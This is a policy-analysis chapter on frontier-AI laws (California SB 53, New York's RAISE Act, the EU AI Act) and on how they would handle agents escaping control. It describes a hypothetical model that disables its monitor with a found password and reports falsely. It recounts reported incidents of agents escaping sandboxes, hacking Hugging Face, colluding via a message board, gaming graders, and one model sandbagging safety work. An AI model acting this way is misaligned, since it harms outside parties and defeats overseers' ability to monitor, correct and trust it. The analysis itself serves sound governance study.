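California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident in which a frontier model plays a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in doing more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk of such an incident must be foreseeable and more than trivial. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

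New York's amended RAISE Act, published on the State Senate's website, copies this definition almost word for word. Both states therefore set a threshold for calling a risk catastrophic, which NIST did not. But the category has no upper limit, like the top band of the manufacturer's risk matrix, so a $1.1 billion accident and a $5 trillion one carry the same duties and the same maximum fine. The words "single incident" could also exclude some large losses. If one flaw in a shared model cost 20,000 companies $80,000 each, the total would be $1.6 billion, but a court might treat the losses as 20,000 small incidents.

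Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The manufacturer with the invoice agent has no duties under either law. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would also avoid most of the duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product.

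The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. Under Article 3, the risk must come from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no revenue threshold.

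This covers more kinds of harm than the American laws do but is harder to apply. A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 makes it more concrete. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

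### What developers have to publish and report

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it governs this work internally. It must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This last requirement addresses the objection that much of the danger arises before any customer is involved, although the law lets the developer decide how much danger is acceptable.

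When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. Releasing a model without such a report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now break the law. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in 2025 without clearly explaining why, which they would now have to do.

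Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". The law also protects employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. An engineer in another department who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

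The RAISE Act follows the same plan, with some stricter terms. A developer must describe its practices "in detail" and needs the state's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also describes a dedicated office, funded by fees on developers, that can write further rules. The act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter.

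Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer to evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The two American laws require developers to describe how they reduce risk but, unlike the AI Act, do not require them to reduce it.

Signing the code of practice is the easiest way for a developer to show that it complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory has to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, go ahead only if its model stays within that level, and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The developer chooses the level, but the AI Office sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

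| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 calculations | 10^26 calculations | Presumption above 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
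| Definition of catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same | No figures |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
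| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### Stricter versions and attempts at delay

Both American laws are milder than the bills that came before them. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Both states ended up requiring disclosure instead of banning dangerous releases.

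Eight days before Hochul signed the act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm DWT, the order directs federal agencies to challenge laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The trade publication Government Technology reported that states that did not comply risked losing federal broadband funding.

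An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however. Overriding one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A comprehensive federal AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic still had not passed in mid-November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The White House accord of September 2026 sets up only a voluntary federal review of models, which cannot override a state statute.

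Under both state laws, the state can accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict, though New York still requires a copy. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress replaced both laws with a weaker standard, developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties for models with systemic risk. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties, but newer frontier models have no grace period.

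### A model that switches off its monitor

Suppose a large developer sells its models in California, New York and the EU. On Monday, 1 February 2027, four weeks before the planned release of a new model, its engineers learn from the logs that the model, when asked to tidy up old files on the company's computers, found an administrator's password and used it to turn off the software monitoring it. The model then finished the job and reported that nothing unusual had happened. Nobody outside the company noticed or was harmed.

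In California, the developer first has to decide whether this was a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or the catastrophic harm described above, but one clause requires none of these. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The stolen password and the false report seem to meet the first two conditions. The developer judges, at least at first, whether they also demonstrate that increased risk.

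If the developer decides that they do, it must tell the Office of Emergency Services by 16 February. Otherwise it doesn't have to file an incident report, but the episode ought to influence its next assessment of internal use, which it has to summarise for the state. The clause would not apply if the model had broken its permissions openly, or only in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

New York uses the same definition but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the logs were clear enough on Monday to support that belief, the report is due on Thursday, 4 February, and the developer can't delay it by continuing its internal inquiry. An early draft of the act on the New York State Senate's website would have fitted this case better. Its definition of a safety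 incident included a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested, with or without deception, if that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The EU would probably not require an incident report, because the AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it causes actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside computer, the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have applied. A signatory would still have to treat the episode as evidence about loss of control and reassess the model before going ahead. By 1 March it would also have to give the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

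None of the three laws automatically prevents the release on 1 March. If the developer's framework promised to hold back any model that tampers with monitoring, releasing this one would break both state laws. But the developer could change the framework on 20 February, release the model on 1 March, and wait until 22 March to publicly justify the change, when customers would have been using the model for three weeks. Under these laws, only the European Commission has explicit power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To use that power here, officials would have to understand the danger from a report the developer wrote.

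### Regulating the company instead of the model

In the hypothetical episode, the developer's conduct matters as much as the model's, because the developer left an administrator's password where an agent could find it and checked the logs only afterwards. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that law should focus on the large companies that build the most powerful AI, not on individual models or their uses.

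Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold based on training goes out of date as developers find other ways to make AI more capable. They also argue that many of the worst risks come from how a company operates across all its models, including how it guards its research secrets and what it lets models do internally. Regulating every use of AI instead would burden thousands of ordinary businesses, such as manufacturers. Financial regulators already oversee whole companies. A bank supervisor, for example, examines the bank's capital and controls but does not approve each loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether the rules apply to it. This test would cover a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything, which SB 53's revenue test does not.

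The point about thresholds has become stronger since they wrote. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) examines non-model gains, its term for improvements in capability that do not come from a better underlying model. A developer or user can achieve these gains by letting a model work longer on each problem, connecting it to tools and other agents, or giving it rare data or equipment. In one example, a small open model matched a much larger OpenAI reasoning model after researchers had the small model generate many answers and combine them. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

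These gains could weaken the American thresholds in particular. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the calculations used to train and later modify a model, but not those used to run it. A company could take a model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations, run hundreds of copies together as agents, and get dangerous abilities that neither law would cover. The EU's lower threshold would cover that model, but developers can stay below that threshold too.

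Goemans and colleagues think company-level rules can help, for example by requiring extra review whenever a developer gives a model much longer to reason. But they call such rules a foundation that needs other measures on top. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which any such law would cover, and the rest at the research organisation GovAI, so their objections are worth checking against existing laws.

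Their first objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw such a model after release, so good governance at the company protects people only until then. The objection is very strong when the risk is misuse, but weaker when the risk is a model that escapes control inside the developer before release, like the one that turned off its monitor.

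They also worry about dispersed development, in which no single organisation is responsible. One group might release a model, a second might train it further, and a third might build an agent from it. If a thousand people then ran that agent, a supervisor would not know whom to inspect. Company-level rules suit today's frontier because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they would become less useful if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop.

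Goemans and colleagues also warn that licensing or entry requirements may favour established companies. A compliance department costing $5 million a year would take up 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only 0.025% at one earning $20 billion. This objection is fairly weak against SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from the expensive duties and doesn't require anyone to get permission to start. It would be stronger against a licensing system, which is also the kind of rule most likely to stop a dangerous model.

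Their last objection, that organisational governance can turn into a formality, is the most serious for the two state laws. SB 53 lists subjects a framework has to address but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer can satisfy much of the list with a competent document. Company-level regulation can be more demanding. Bank supervisors, for example, visit banks, examine their records and can order changes. Neither state law gives an official comparable powers over a developer.

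### Who has enforced anything

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, which the group argued triggered further safeguards. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also act independently for long periods, and that it did not believe this model could. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the regulated company wrote, because the company can also say what the rule meant. No penalty appears to have followed.

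California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which the company's experimental agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The case could become the first major test of whether a state can hold a developer responsible for a model it was still testing.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. Both are much older than SB 53. SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas a nuisance case can lead to a court order to stop the dangerous activity, which Barmann reports Bonta wants. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation.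 It also lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it takes misalignment seriously. The court has not yet decided the case.

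If the figure of 80 is right, SB 53 has a large gap. Unless an episode killed or injured someone or caused more than $1 billion in damage, only the clause on deception could have required the developer to report it. Regulators might therefore receive reports of almost none of the near misses they could learn from. Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses would need that information.

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI case largely fits that prediction, since the investigation followed an attack that was already public. It also shows that the attorney general can do a good deal once he has a reason to investigate. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins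 Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes 15 states, most without a frontier AI law of their own, seeking answers about the same attack.

New York is still staffing its new AI oversight office, which got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration website on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Both teams are small for supervising some of the richest companies in the world, although fees on developers should let the office grow.

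### Twenty-six minutes of revenue

OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025. At $20 billion a year, a developer takes in enough to pay SB 53's maximum fine in about 26 minutes and New York's fine for a repeat violation in under an hour and 20 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. A state could charge several violations at once, but the maximum fines for a hundred violations in California would total $100 million, or 0.5% of annual revenue.

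In the insurance example, a programme that halved the developer's risk of causing a disaster would cost it a net $175 million a year, so it would skip the programme. A $1 million fine would not change that decision even if it were certain. If the developer earned $20 billion a year and risked the full European fine each year it skipped the programme, the programme would make financial sense once the chance of being fined exceeded about 29%. That is a real incentive if the Commission is willing to impose the maximum. But the Commission would also have to show that the law required the programme, and a broad duty to reduce systemic risk does not specify any particular programme.

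The American laws therefore have to work mostly through information. Disclosure can change conduct when people see what is disclosed and can act on it. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell, after the county made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Later researchers disputed the effect on illness. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, but a person who might die in an engineered pandemic is usually not the developer's customer and cannot avoid the risk by choosing another model.

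Both states also keep much of the most useful information from the public by exempting incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. There are sound reasons for this, since a report may describe a weakness that attackers could exploit, and companies may be more candid in private. But it prevents buyers, insurers and outside researchers from comparing developers' records. California will start publishing the total number of reported incidents in 2027 and New York in 2028, but neither will identify the developers involved.

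The laws have clearly affected developers' documentation, as OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 shows. There is much less evidence that they have made a developer delay a model or strengthen a safeguard. Anthropic dropped its strictest promise in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The law required only that Anthropic publish the new policy and justify the change, which it did.

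The laws may reward vague promises. A developer that promises to hold back any model that tampers with monitoring can be fined for breaking that promise, while one that promises to "take appropriate steps" is much harder to catch in a violation. Stelling and colleagues gave higher marks for firm wording, but such wording carries more legal risk under SB 53. New York's requirement for detail works against this incentive, and the ban on misleading statements may deter the emptiest promises.

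A New York bill would deal with the problem more directly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require the state's new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to review those standards every year in light of new science and any incidents. It would also have to decide what level of risk is unreasonable. Neither state has done this yet, and none of the twelve developers had quantified that level in their frameworks.

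## OpenAI's security failures and pauses in 2026

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on developers to report their internal failures. The most detailed public record of such a failure comes from OpenAI, whose models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's reports and later news coverage show fairly clearly who noticed the danger, whom they told and who could have stopped the work.

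### Ten weeks from the first note to the shutdown

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In many training tasks the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet.

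The attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out the most its models could do. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part.

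| Date | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | Evaluations and training continued |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and the message board | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Security staff found that agents had taken control of the software service | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
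| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | It reported the attack to law enforcement |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. The staff who investigated it found both the message board and the test behind it, but failed to act on what they found. Their decision may have looked reasonable, since scanning a network is roughly what a model does in a hacking test. But the information also did not reach the leaders in charge of the response, who eight days later still did not know that the message board existed.

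On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days earlier and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had called in law enforcement without knowing who the attacker was.

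During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security sensors.

### Who could stop the work

The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI's top management the final say on safeguards, but on 27 June on-call staff had to make the decision. OpenAI's August action plan included clarifying who may pause or end a run, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests these rules had not been clear enough in June.

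Top executives had received a more general warning. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of 29 September, describes emails that two employees sent them months before the breach. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

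The Times saw the messages, but the claim about what followed comes only from the employees. OpenAI's own findings support the substance of their warning. The company used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the tests that led to the attack.

In the Times report, as summarised in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that the company had to improve faster.

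An internal channel is of limited use if it leads to people who are trying to meet a release date. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework 0% for internal audit. An auditor who reported to the board and had no release date to meet could have checked whether the monitors covered the hacking tests and told the directors.

David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier releases, resigned and made a broader complaint in *The Atlantic* in October. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), he said OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary. He wants AI laboratories to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. This is one former employee's account, but few people probably knew better how the framework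 worked in practice.

### Two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The breach was one reason, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as another. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen and attack its own research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold afterwards.

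By 26 August OpenAI had also changed its rules to require automated monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests that involved tools. The most serious alerts would page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expected them to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

On 20 September another research model escaped containment during training. It was doing a search task and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.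 If the alert was of the most serious kind, the run went on for five times as long as the August rule allowed.

OpenAI had written a safety case for this work. According to a company statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and the monitoring detected it. The safety case apparently failed at the next step, which was stopping the run after the alarm.

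OpenAI ended the affected run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the wider pause by 26 September and says the whole pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked the system again to look for other gaps. The company set those conditions and judged for itself when it had met them. The accord that developers signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary and gave nobody else the power to make that judgment.

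Both pauses still count in favour of institutional oversight. OpenAI paused its most valuable work, at what it called significant cost, though no law required it to. But each pause followed a failure, and when employees asked for more monitoring before any breach had occurred, they were reminded of the release date.

### What counted as an incident

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. Unnamed sources supplied the figure. In each incident, a frontier model had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around guardrails, escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, setting up a message board or trying to avoid a monitor.

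The count includes both failed and successful attempts, and it combines internal tests with real use. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone.

The number of tests matters because developers carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of the runs of one experiment, in which the model could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents, all of which could have occurred in tests designed to provoke them.

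Narrower definitions give far smaller numbers. California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. According to 杨's summary, the Times reported just over ten notable cases there. A reader who saw only one of these three figures could think the problem was either minor or out of control.

Insurers of AI lack a claims record, and they could not set a price from this total of tens of thousands of incidents. They would also need to know how many runs there had been in all, whether each attempt succeeded, and whether it affected anyone outside. Before a court could charge for near misses, as Weil proposes, somebody would have to separate the few episodes that could have become disasters from thousands of blocked attempts to read a forbidden file.

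OpenAI has begun to publish some of this information, though it still chooses which cases to describe. In mid-September it disclosed six more incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

### The November controls

OpenAI set out its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also uses safety cases more widely. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

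The central halt addresses the failure of 20 September, when a working switch would have let the person who acknowledged the alert end the run in under a minute. It would not have helped on 27 June, when staff looked at the evidence and decided that no halt was needed. On 19 July, most of the five and a half hours seems to have gone into working out what was happening, which a faster switch would not have shortened. The 30-minute rule addresses the June and July cases better because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

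The ban on live internet access is sensible, but the ExploitGym agents were not allowed to use the internet either. They reached it through a service that OpenAI had connected for another purpose. The ban therefore works only if OpenAI finds such routes before the agents do, which is why continual testing matters. OpenAI relies on its strongest models for this testing, and in the same month it reported that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, had quietly done worse work on some safety research.

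The staged reviews would not cover the model that did most of the damage in the summer. It was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and a model that stays in research does not reach the first review. A safety case would cover such a model only if OpenAI required one before training or testing, as the company proposed for the whole industry in September.

Even so, OpenAI now responds much faster. Agents first reached the internet through the software service in late May, and OpenAI did not shut the activity down until 20 July, about eight weeks later. In September, OpenAI took less than three hours. Much of the improvement came from rules about who must watch, who must be alerted and what they must do next. Better engineering also helped, since the rules would achieve little without monitors that can recognise the behaviour.

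### Beyond the reach of customers

None of the manufacturer's controls, from the payment cap to AIUC's quarterly tests, could have affected these events, because the ExploitGym agents were working for OpenAI on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face, the outside company that suffered the damage, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

Other developers also had serious incidents before release. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the breach that their models had hacked real systems during tests before deployment. Google has since disclosed a similar case, according to 杨.

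Outsiders often learned of these incidents late or had to discover them on their own. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems before it knew the source. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and the authorities did not hear of it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of damage.

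Released models cause security incidents too. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Axios's count includes incidents from real use. But OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, instead of in its research settings. Customers were getting a much safer version of the technology than the one OpenAI was running internally, so they would have learned little about the danger by inspecting the product.

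Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical ability to throttle their systems. Such a law would bind developers directly, which a buyer's contract seldom does.

### Why the models did it

Commentators disagreed about whether this was an alignment problem. Transformer called it a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, while Komaitis (2026), in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, thought the argument over alignment risked missing the main point. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the human-built test environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific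 American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, not a model with malicious goals of its own.

OpenAI's investigation supports calling it both. The sandbox had holes, but the models had also learned in training to look for them. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model.

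Impossible tasks made things worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Task for task, an unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to join the board.

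Many of them kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the correct answers, because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the days of hacking did not raise their scores.

Agents also took instructions from one another. One recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted "GO" on the board. A few refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". The training had evidently given the models some sense of what they should not do, but they did not reliably act on it under pressure from other agents.

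A halt switch doesn't address any of these causes, but OpenAI's August plan also included measures aimed at them: graders that look at how a model finished a task, rewards for stopping when a task is broken, and training to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. After the September escape, OpenAI decided to abandon the model involved and start a new training run with further alignment work. Its remedies therefore included changes to training as well as pauses and review boards. The institutional measures can show results in minutes and hours, but there is little public evidence yet on whether the new training changes what models try to do.

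Outside investigators could examine only part of the question. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI and covers events from 26 June to 13 July, a period that starts after the first notes in May. METR, where two of the three investigators work, wants investigators to have deeper access. The Decoder reports that it would like them to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. That is alignment research, but somebody with authority over the developer would have to secure the access.

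Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably argue that the case supports their view, since the missing safeguards were the ones they recommend, such as minimal access, monitoring and circuit breakers. The AI Futures Project could point out that the agents found previously unknown flaws, took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read the credentials of its security sensors. Both readings fit what happened in July, but they lead to different expectations about stronger models.

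OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat flattering, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this very attack. It also depends on the agents having written down what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the automatic graders. OpenAI found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. An agent that kept its plans out of its written reasoning might not trigger an alert, and then no one would give the order that the 35-second halt requires.

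## The White House accord of September 2026

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, two days before OpenAI's second pause was due to end. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, because it is President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The accord is voluntary and consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Almost everything in it comes from ordinary corporate practice: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

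### The four layers and the three lines

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord in layers. The first consists of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Several signatories had recently had this problem. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment.

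An internal team then checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, hears from the people who run the controls and from both groups that check them, and makes sure problems get fixed.

In the three lines model, the engineers who run the controls are the first line, like the accounts team that runs the invoice agent. The internal team most closely resembles internal audit, the third line. The accord doesn't clearly give anyone below the board the job of the second line, a risk function that challenges decisions. Someone in that role at a developer might ask why stricter safeguards apply only once a model gives a novice significant help with a weapon, when a little help might be dangerous enough.

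Even so, the internal team would fill a gap. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks in 2025, and seven of them, including OpenAI's, scored zero for internal audit.

### Alignment as something to monitor

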